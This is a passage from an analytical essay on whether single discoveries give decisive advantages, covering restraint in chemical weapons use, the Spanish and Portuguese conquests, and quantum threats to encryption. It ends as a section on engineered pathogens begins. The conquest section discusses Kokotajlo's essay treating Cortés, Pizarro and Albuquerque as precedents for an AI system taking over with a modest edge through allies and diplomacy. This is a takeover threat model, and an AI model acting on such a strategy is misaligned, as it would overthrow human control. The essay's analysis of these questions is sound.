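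In an earlier article, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Legro puts more weight on how armies thought wars should be fought. German officers wanted fast movement and encirclement, and gas would have clogged their supply lines. British officers disliked gas because they saw it as a weapon for chemists, and the Royal Air Force didn't want it to take the place of explosive and incendiary bombs.

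His best evidence is a series of incidents that could have started a gas war. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army decided the Polish high command hadn't ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated air and water, and the Allies tried to hide the cause. Even in 1945, as Germany collapsed, its army gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport so that no accident would provide the Allies with an excuse to use gas.

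The generals' fear of retaliation could also explain most of this. Halder, for one, seems to have worried that publicity would lead to a gas war. One British decision looks more like dislike of gas than fear of it. In 1942 Britain ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because it feared gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

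The third explanation is the law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep stocks, and in practice it worked as a promise not to use gas first. Price and Tannenwald show in *Norms and Deterrence* that its history was partly accidental. Delegates at The Hague banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had developed them, largely because they thought the ban didn't matter. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. This frightened the public so much that governments tried to ban gas again, and diplomats could present the new ban as merely confirming the old one.

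Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which burned whole cities. They answer that decades of treaties and speeches had marked gas as a weapon that a government might choose not to use. Legal and moral opposition had also kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, which helps explain why they were badly prepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald don't claim that the protocol alone stopped Hitler.

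They also list wars, including Korea and Vietnam, in which armies refrained from using lethal gas even though the enemy couldn't retaliate with it. On the Pacific islands, American troops burned Japanese soldiers out of caves with flamethrowers but didn't gas them, even though the United States had no reason to fear retaliation in kind and didn't ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. Neither deterrence nor a strict reading of the law can explain that. A broader feeling that gas was illegitimate probably mattered, at least in Washington, but it can hardly explain Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering Jews in gas chambers at the same time.

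ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) argues that modern armies don't use chemical weapons because gas doesn't work for the way they fight. Price and Tannenwald, however, argue that military staffs have often rated gas highly. A British review in 1939, for example, expected chemical troops to play a larger part than in the previous war. The two views are closer than they look, because the value of gas depends so much on the target. Gas is very effective against people without masks but achieves little against a mobile army equipped with them.

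### People without masks

The balance that kept gas off the European battlefields protected states that could shield their soldiers and retaliate, but it did much less for anyone else. The text of the 1899 Hague declaration included this limit, binding its signatories only in wars with one another.

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 against people who had little protection and no gas of their own. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia didn't deserve to rank as a civilized nation. Some observers took the attacks as a sign that gas would be routine in the next European war. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) notes that Italy and Japan used gas against weaker opponents, while the Axis powers were presumably deterred from using it on enemies who also had it.

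A strong ally could extend the protection by threatening to retaliate on another country's behalf. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. The promise alarmed his chiefs of staff because it meant Britain could be drawn into a gas war by events on the Soviet front. Britain did not offer China the same protection that year.

In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iran, which couldn't retaliate on a similar scale, and in 1988 it gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians to death in Halabja. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war with Iran. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that views on the matter differed and that they lived on "a civilized continent". Civilians are also easy targets for private groups, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

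Price (2013), in *taboo or not taboo 2*, saw some good news in the Syrian civil war. After a large chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, both sides denied using such weapons, which suggested that no government wanted to defend them openly. Syria also agreed to give up its stocks. Price has a point, because in 1915 Germany had argued openly that gas was no crueler than artillery. But a government that expects to get away with a denial can keep using gas while respecting the taboo in public. Reports of chemical attacks in Syria rose again and peaked in April 2014, according to *Effects of Two Chlorine Gas Attacks on Hospital Admission and Clinical Outcomes*, a study of patients from the town of Kafr Zita. Both attacks in the study used chlorine, against which the British army had found a workable defense within ten weeks in 1915.

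## European conquest and unequal weapons

The Ethiopians whom Italy gassed in 1935–36 had no masks and little time to find any. From the 1490s on, many other peoples faced European weapons they had never seen before, and some lost their capitals within two or three years. According to History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. This history supports the decisive-discovery view better than any other, at least the version in which one side wins outright.

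### Three small forces

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage. He wrote the essay to find out whether an AI system could take over without overwhelming power. He says he isn't a historian, but the conquests he describes were fast.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. (Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives him 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon.) He took the emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, the island capital of more than 200,000 people. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the city's people drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses.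 Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and the city fell in August, 28 months after he landed.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just beaten his brother in a civil war, had about 40,000 soldiers nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed him at a meeting, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him. The Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533, although Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

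The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim, which under a plan of 1506 was to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, and no epidemic helped him. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, which is generous, since Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year.

Three such conquests within a few decades, all by people from the same part of Europe, are unlikely to be luck. But failures were more common than Kokotajlo suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Spanish territory again.

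Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have taken over Mexico. The conquistadors also had experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The conquistadors were good at judging whom they could win over and which promises they could safely break.

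This partly answers the charge of single-key reasoning. The general with the cable enzyme has too few trained crews to attack thousands of substations. Cortés also had too few soldiers, but he recruited more from among the Aztecs' enemies.

### Smallpox and Tlaxcala

Several of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease, not skill or weapons, had destroyed the American empires. He added a caveat that his claim might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

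In Mexico, the timing mostly supports Kokotajlo's account. Smallpox came with the force sent to arrest Cortés and reached Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled. As Kokotajlo points out, it also struck Cortés's allies, and Cortés still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. But the epidemic helped Cortés more than that account suggests. Most Spaniards were immune because they had survived smallpox in childhood. The disease killed Cuitláhuac, the new Aztec emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, and it killed leaders among the allies, which gave Cortés a say in choosing their successors.

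An epidemic, probably also smallpox, reached Peru several years before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Kokotajlo and his critics also disagree about what a 90 percent loss of population would mean. Kokotajlo argues that an empire 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong after losing 90 percent of its strength, so the conquest remains astonishing. His critics reply that a society that has lost nine people in ten has much less than a tenth of its former strength, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in the harvest. Both arguments use a figure that is too high for 1521. Mexico's population took roughly a century of epidemics to fall that far, and most people were still alive when the Spaniards took the capital. Disease is therefore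 a better explanation of how the Spaniards could later betray their allies and keep the country than of how they took the capital.

The allies explain more of the fighting. Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Many of the rest came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés in 1519 before joining him. When he fled to them in 1520, they could have destroyed him, but they sheltered him because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

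In a passage reproduced by the blog Far Outliers (2012), Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes of the conquest, and says that without any one of them the expeditions would have been much more likely to fail. Kokotajlo can accept the point about disunity, since he thinks the conquistadors won largely by diplomacy. But disunity weakens the comparison with a decisive discovery, because the 500 Spaniards joined one side in a war and ended up in charge of it, rather than defeating millions of people.

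### Swords, horses, guns and boats

Restall considers the long steel sword more important than guns or horses. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* agrees about the sword but says he underrates the other weapons. According to SuperSummary, he accepts that weapons mattered but objects to the idea that "weaponry explains everything", which he sees as a new form of an old myth of Spanish superiority.

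The Spaniards' equipment worked best in combination. A swordsman had to get close to his enemy, and armor helped him survive until he did. On open ground, riders could scatter foot soldiers who had never faced cavalry, but horses were much less useful in mountain gorges or on the causeways into Tenochtitlan. Guns were slow to load, and powder was scarce. Cortés made better use of his cannon by mounting some on 13 boats, which cut off the city's supplies by water even though the Aztecs had about 400 boats. The Spaniards also needed ocean-going ships to bring their equipment to America.

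The defenders began to adapt at once. During the siege the Aztecs drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the Spanish boats and fixed captured sword blades to poles. In 1536, less than four years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa, Manco Inca led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time to adapt. They learned to fight on horseback, drove the Spaniards out of seven towns between 1598 and 1604, and stayed independent until the 1880s. They also had no emperor to capture and no capital to seize. A centralized empire can raise a much larger army, but an invader who takes its ruler or capital may defeat it quickly, long before its soldiers learn how to fight cavalry.

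### Why European guns improved

China had gunpowder first, but Europeans used it to conquer much of the world. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman asks why Europeans pushed the technology further than the people they learned it from. Gunpowder was ideal for conquest, he told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), because it "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". He argues that European rulers were in a tournament, in which the winner took the prize and whoever spent more was more likely to win.

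In a simple version, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to fight at all and then buys *z* units of military strength at a cost of *c* per unit. The first ruler's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂). If each makes the best reply to the other, they buy *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) units between them. The ruler with the higher unit cost, *c*₂, gains by fighting only if

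*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

With a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and unit costs of 1, each ruler buys 25 units and expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Both fight, and their gunmakers learn something from every war. If the second ruler's unit cost is 3, perhaps because it is bad at collecting taxes, it would fight only for a prize of at least 160. It therefore stays out when the prize is 100, and the first ruler, with no rival, has little reason to buy better guns.

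Europe had many evenly matched rulers who kept fighting one another. Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* argues that China had low taxes and fought mainly nomads, so its government spent less on its navy and invested in gunpowder only from time to time. On this account, Europe's advantage came from steady spending over centuries rather than from a single decisive discovery. The spread of gunpowder did not produce a lasting balance, because some of those who copied it went on improving it much faster than others.

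The political scientist Jason Sharman objects that this advantage came too late to explain the early conquests. *Myths of military revolution* argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that had transformed war within Europe. Kings built huge armies of musketeers and pikemen to fight one another, but small, half-private bands made most of the conquests abroad. When Portuguese and Habsburg rulers did send large armies to North Africa, they lost men and money on a vast scale, according to a review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books. Omani forces captured Portuguese Mombasa in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications.

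Sharman thinks Europeans got their foothold in Asia by finding local allies and deferring to powerful rulers. According to the summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, they controlled the sea largely by default, because the land empires took little interest in it. Albuquerque's ports look less like a conquest of Asia if the Asian powers barely cared who held them. The timing of European expansion also supports Sharman. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800, so more than half of the 84 percent came later.

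He overstates the case for the later eighteenth century. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and its command of the sea helped Britain defeat the kingdom of Mysore. But Hoffman claims only that Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A small yearly advantage could go unnoticed for generations before it became overwhelming. If European guns had improved by 1 percent a year more than everyone else's, they would have been 1.6 times as good after fifty years and almost 20 times as good after three hundred.

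### Adwa and Omdurman

By the late nineteenth century, European weapons were far deadlier than those of 1519, but a ruler with money could buy many of them. Two battles in northeastern Africa, thirty months apart, suggest how much access to such weapons mattered. The figures are approximate, especially those for Ethiopian losses.

| | Adwa, March 1, 1896 | Omdurman, September 2, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
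| European-led army | 17,700 (Italian and Eritrean) | 25,800 (British, Egyptian and Sudanese) |
| Opposing army | 100,000 (Ethiopian) | 52,000 (Sudanese Mahdist) |
| Killed on the European-led side | 6,000–7,000 | 48 |
| Killed on the opposing side | 4,000–5,000 | 11,000 |

The Mahdists, followers of a religious movement, had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer and took its rifles. By 1898 those rifles were worn and the ammunition was poor. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile, and he had built about 230 miles of railway across the desert to supply them. The Mahdists attacked over open ground in daylight, and most of them never got close. About 230 of them died for every soldier Kitchener lost. Nearly half of his dead were killed in one cavalry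 charge, in which the British gave up their advantage in firepower by fighting at close quarters with lances and swords.

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles and cannon. European governments agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa, but they were rivals, and French and Russian suppliers kept arming him. Italy itself had sent him thousands of rifles when it hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. At Adwa in 1896, the Italian columns lost touch with one another during a night march with bad maps, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. More than a third of the Italian army died, and that October Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence.

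Menelik's purchases explain only part of the difference, because he also had far more men than the Italians. Lanchester's square law, a standard model of battles fought with aimed fire, measures an army's strength as the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. The Ethiopians outnumbered the Italians by about 5.6 to 1, so each Italian would have had to be about 32 times as effective as an Ethiopian to make the fight even. At Omdurman the same calculation gives a factor of only about 4. The Italians might therefore have lost even if the Ethiopians had been much worse armed. The death tolls are better evidence of the rifles' effect than the victory is, since the Ethiopians attacked a modern army and probably lost fewer men than it did.

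People who expect a balance to form can take encouragement from Adwa. Ethiopia could buy modern weapons without having to invent or manufacture them. It needed money, a government that could assemble a large army, several years of warning, and sellers who distrusted one another. The Aztecs had a government and an army, but no warning and nobody to sell them cannon. Ethiopia's safety also depended on keeping up with newer weapons. When Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and gas, its troops reached the Ethiopian capital in seven months.

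Someone who expects one side to win outright can accept all of this and still point to the order of events. O'Keefe's remark that a temporary advantage can have permanent results fits Mexico better than almost any other case. Sharman's statement that Europeans "didn't win in the end" is fair as a judgment on their empires, which fell. But Mexico became independent only in 1821, three hundred years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, and the new state was not a restored Aztec one. Asian Review of Books makes a similar point about Peru, which it says is not Incan in the way that India is Indian.

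## Encryption and the quantum computer

Cryptographers have had more than thirty years' warning that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption behind most online banking, shopping and private messages. Nobody is known to have built one that large. Since one mathematical discovery could defeat the encryption on an enormous number of systems, quantum codebreaking is about as close as a real technology comes to the case of one decisive discovery.

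### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it.

The best-known version, RSA, works with remainders. Suppose a bank picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. To decrypt it, the bank calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The number 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. When the bank divides 31⁷ by 33, the remainder is 4, the original message.

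An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, and needs the two prime factors of 33 to find the private exponent. Those are easy to find, but RSA-2048, a common standard, uses a 617-digit product. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations. At a billion billion operations a second, that is about 165 million years.

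Most secure connections use a public-key method only to agree on a key. They then switch to a faster symmetric cipher, which uses the same key at both ends.

### One discovery, made twice

British government mathematicians discovered all this first and kept it secret. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, argued that encryption without a shared secret was possible, though he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The scheme is almost RSA, except that the sender also uses the product of the primes as the exponent. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. He noted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that its security depended on "no one discovering a good algorithm" for the eavesdropper's problem, as the security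 of every public-key method in use still does.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the general idea and a key-agreement method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its discovery until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

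GCHQ's monopoly therefore lasted nearly seven years for the idea and about four for the RSA scheme, and it ended without a spy or a leak. Outsiders had the same problem and needed little besides mathematics to solve it. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb had been better protected, because rivals also had to produce plutonium.

The discovery strongly favored defenders. In the Second World War, teams of gifted codebreakers could read the ciphers of great powers. Today anyone can download free software with encryption that no government is known to be able to break, although governments can still steal a password or exploit a flaw in the surrounding software. Tabarrok's claim that cybersecurity has stayed stable obscures this change, because people put their money and medical records online only once they could protect them.

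### What Shor discovered

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, one can take another number, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 7, 16, 13, 25, 10, 4, 28, 31, 19 and 1, and then the list repeats.

The pattern has ten entries, and the fifth is 10. The numbers on either side of 10 are 9, which shares the factor 3 with 33, and 11, which shares the factor 11. This works because 10² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 10² − 1, which equals 9 × 11, is a multiple of 33. Some starting numbers give a pattern of odd length or a useless middle entry, and the solution is to try another.

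For a 617-digit number, the list is far too long for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can calculate with a vast number of exponents at once. A measurement gives only one result, so Shor's algorithm first makes the results interfere like waves, so that the measurement is likely to reveal the length of the pattern.

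A variant of the algorithm breaks Diffie and Hellman's method and the elliptic-curve methods that secure most web connections and cryptocurrencies. But NIST, the American standards agency, believes symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security will still be adequate, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. These ciphers offer little protection, though, if the people using them agreed on the key by a breakable method.

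Shor's algorithm has been public for 32 years, but no one has used it to break a key that anyone relies on, because existing quantum computers make too many errors. The usual estimates assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, and factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. So engineers would have to build each reliable "logical" qubit out of many physical ones and keep correcting errors throughout the calculation. The most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026).

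### How big a machine?

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under one million. He assumed the same hardware, a flat grid of superconducting qubits connected only to their neighbors, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

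Researchers had widely believed that arithmetic with a 2,048-bit number needed at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 three French cryptographers showed that little more than half as many are enough if the computer works with thousands of small remainders instead and keeps only an approximate answer. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the gate count more than a hundredfold and packed idle qubits more tightly, in exchange for a longer calculation.

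Several estimates from 2026 are lower because they assume different kinds of machine. *The Pinnacle Architecture* describes one that connects distant qubits, which makes error correction more efficient. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* describes a machine whose qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
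| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

A quantum computer with neutral atoms as qubits might need as few as 10,000 of them to break these codes, but it would be slow. With 26,000 atoms, breaking an elliptic-curve key might take a few days, and breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long.

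The low figures depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated. The main cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go 100 years without one kind of error, while Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, has reached 44 minutes, as UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports. If the qubits lasted around an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that Pinnacle needs ten connections per qubit and error-correcting codes that researchers have barely simulated. They consider a larger, simpler grid more feasible. Most of them work for Google, which builds such grids, so both sides favor the kind of machine they are building.

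The number of operations is still falling too. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for better circuits and cut Gidney's count by up to 78.6 percent. Their design with 2,433 logical qubits, compared with roughly 1,400 in his, is the first to need fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, though it wouldn't necessarily need fewer physical qubits.

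Even a working quantum computer would break keys one at a time. At 3.14 days per key, it could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a grid of under half a million qubits could break an elliptic-curve key in 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. Browsers normally agree on a new key for each session, so the machine's owner would have to choose whose messages were worth reading. A key that signs software updates would be a much better target than one person's email, because one forged update could reach millions of computers.

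Babbush and colleagues withheld their attack circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical guarantee that they have a circuit of the stated size that passed a test on 9,000 random inputs. This partly solves the problem Bostrom's Szilard faces of how to warn people without teaching them the method. But the proof still reveals that a better circuit exists, and that fact alone can be valuable to a rival, as the knowledge that an atomic bomb was possible was after Hiroshima.

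### Mosca's inequality

Defenders have to finish changing their encryption well before the machine arrives, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets should therefore change first. His rule is that secrets are lost if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*,

where *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years migration takes, and *Z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

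US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive civilian systems agree on keys, and until 2035 for the rest. Counting from the end of 2026, *Y* is 4 for the sensitive systems. Suppose their files must stay secret for ten years and the quantum computer arrives at the end of 2035, so that *X* is 10 and *Z* is 9. *X* + *Y* is then 14, which exceeds *Z* by 5, so five years of traffic are exposed. Anything an eavesdropper records from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030 will still be sensitive when the quantum computer can decrypt it. For systems that change only at the end of 2035, ten years of traffic are exposed. To avoid any exposure, the agencies would have had to finish by the end of 2025.

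Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are easier to protect in time. Attackers cannot forge them this way until they have a capable quantum computer, so *X* is usually close to zero. The American deadline for signatures on the most sensitive systems is the end of 2031, which makes *Y* equal to 5. With the machine nine years away, that timetable is early enough for signatures, although it is too late for secrets.

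*Z* is the weak point of the calculation. In April 2015 Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key method at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031, according to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*. No break is publicly known, and his estimates implied a 6 in 7 chance of none by 2026. Taken at face value, they now imply a chance of (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or about 42 percent, that one will happen by 2031. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

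### The new locks

The countermeasure, post-quantum cryptography, already exists and runs on ordinary computers. It uses mathematical problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer can't solve efficiently. NIST finalized its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures. On October 27, 2026, it finalized a timetable for retiring the old methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will "deprecate" them after 2030, meaning that anyone who still uses them accepts the risk, and disallow them after 2035.

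The earlier American deadlines follow from a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, the European Union wants critical infrastructure to be ready by 2030. These dates are ambitious, since NIST says past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years after standardization, which would mean 2034 to 2044 this time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) notes that American auditors reported in October 2026 that federal agencies hadn't adequately prepared. For example, the agencies hadn't identified all their vulnerable systems.

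Web browsers are much further ahead, because a few companies can update most of them automatically. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, measures the share of connections that use the new key agreement. For traffic from human users, the share was 29 percent at the start of 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), and Cloudflare reported 52 percent that December. A year later it was 73 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. With bots included, the share was 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a calculation from Cloudflare's data in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

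But only 18 percent of the websites' own servers support the new methods. A message may travel safely from a browser to Cloudflare, then continue to the website under encryption that a quantum computer could break. The certificates that prove a website's identity still use the old signatures. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for finishing the whole change from 2029 to 2027 because it thinks AI-accelerated research has made the work more urgent.

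Post-quantum encryption could have flaws of its own. In 2022 two researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for standardization, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. In late 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new mathematics on lattice problems, the basis of NIST's main key-agreement standard. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) replies that attacks based on this work would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Cloudflare has promoted this encryption for years and has reason to be reassuring, but a running time that long leaves a wide margin for error.

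Many systems use an old and a new encryption method together, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects data if the new method turns out to be breakable, as SIKE did, but only until a quantum computer can break the old one.

### What the new locks can't protect

Upgrading encryption can't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded under the old encryption. An agency can re-encrypt its own files, but not the copies on a foreign government's disks. The habit of paying for security after a disaster is therefore useless here. "If we do that in this case, we lose," the security expert Ari Schwartz told congressional staff, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

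Some property is stuck in the same way. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an early kind of lock that reveals the public key. Babbush and colleagues point out that if the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can move the coins to a safer lock.

These losses are serious but limited, and people can put other defenses in place before the attack is possible. It is as if the power companies had learned of the cable enzyme thirty years before anyone could make it. This is one of the best examples for the equilibrium view, though it depends on Shor having published his discovery and on quantum computers being so hard to build.

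### A break that stays secret

A government that built a quantum computer able to break encryption would have good reason to hide it. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the public might not learn of such an advance until it was too late. The most famous example of secret codebreaking is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, many of them enciphered with the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read German messages for most of the war, and the story became widely known only in 1974.

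Codebreakers can keep exploiting a secret break only while the victim trusts the cipher. The German navy suspected a leak more than once, but its investigators cleared Enigma. To preserve that trust, the British often delayed attacking a Mediterranean supply convoy revealed by Ultra until a plane had flown past it, so that the crews would blame the plane. The Germans could also interrupt the codebreaking without discovering it. In February 1942 they added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines, and Bletchley couldn't read most of that traffic for about ten months.

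Historians disagree about how much Ultra achieved. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought it shortened the war by at least two years and perhaps four. He reasoned that without it, losses at sea and a longer campaign in North Africa would have delayed the invasion of France. Skeptics reply that the Red Army was already wearing Germany down and that the atomic bomb was ready three months after Germany surrendered, so they doubt the war would have lasted until 1947 or 1949. The military historian John Keegan stressed that knowing the enemy's plans isn't enough to win. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German attack and still lost the island.

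The skeptics have the stronger case on the longest estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war, because Hinsley's calculation leaves out the atomic bomb. Even Hinsley claims only that Ultra helped the Allies win sooner. The Allies still needed ships, aircraft and armies to act on what they read, and the Germans were reading British convoy codes for part of the same period.

A secret quantum computer would mostly affect *Z*. If a hidden program were four years ahead of public ones, about the lead Cocks had over RSA, *Z* in the earlier example would fall from 9 to 5 and the exposed traffic would grow from five years' worth to nine. Such a program would be harder to hide than Cocks's note, because it would need specialists, factories and money. Outsiders might notice when experts stopped publishing, as Ambros reportedly did with Allied chemists. That clue is becoming less useful now that Google's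 researchers openly withhold their circuits.

A fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers would be more dangerous than a quantum computer, since its discoverer could start reading messages the same day. Nobody has proved whether such a method exists. The post-quantum standards mostly don't rely on factoring, so migrating to them would protect against this discovery too. Until the migration is finished, anyone with the method would have to use it as sparingly as the British used Ultra, because exposure could prompt a quick switch to the replacement for RSA, which most browsers already run.

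## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

People who fear a ruinous discovery often expect it to come from biology, partly because immunizing eight billion people would take far longer than replacing a broken cipher in a browser, which an update can do overnight. A contagious pathogen also needs no factory or bomber after its release, because each person who catches it produces more of it and can infect others. In the scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", one successful attempt would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

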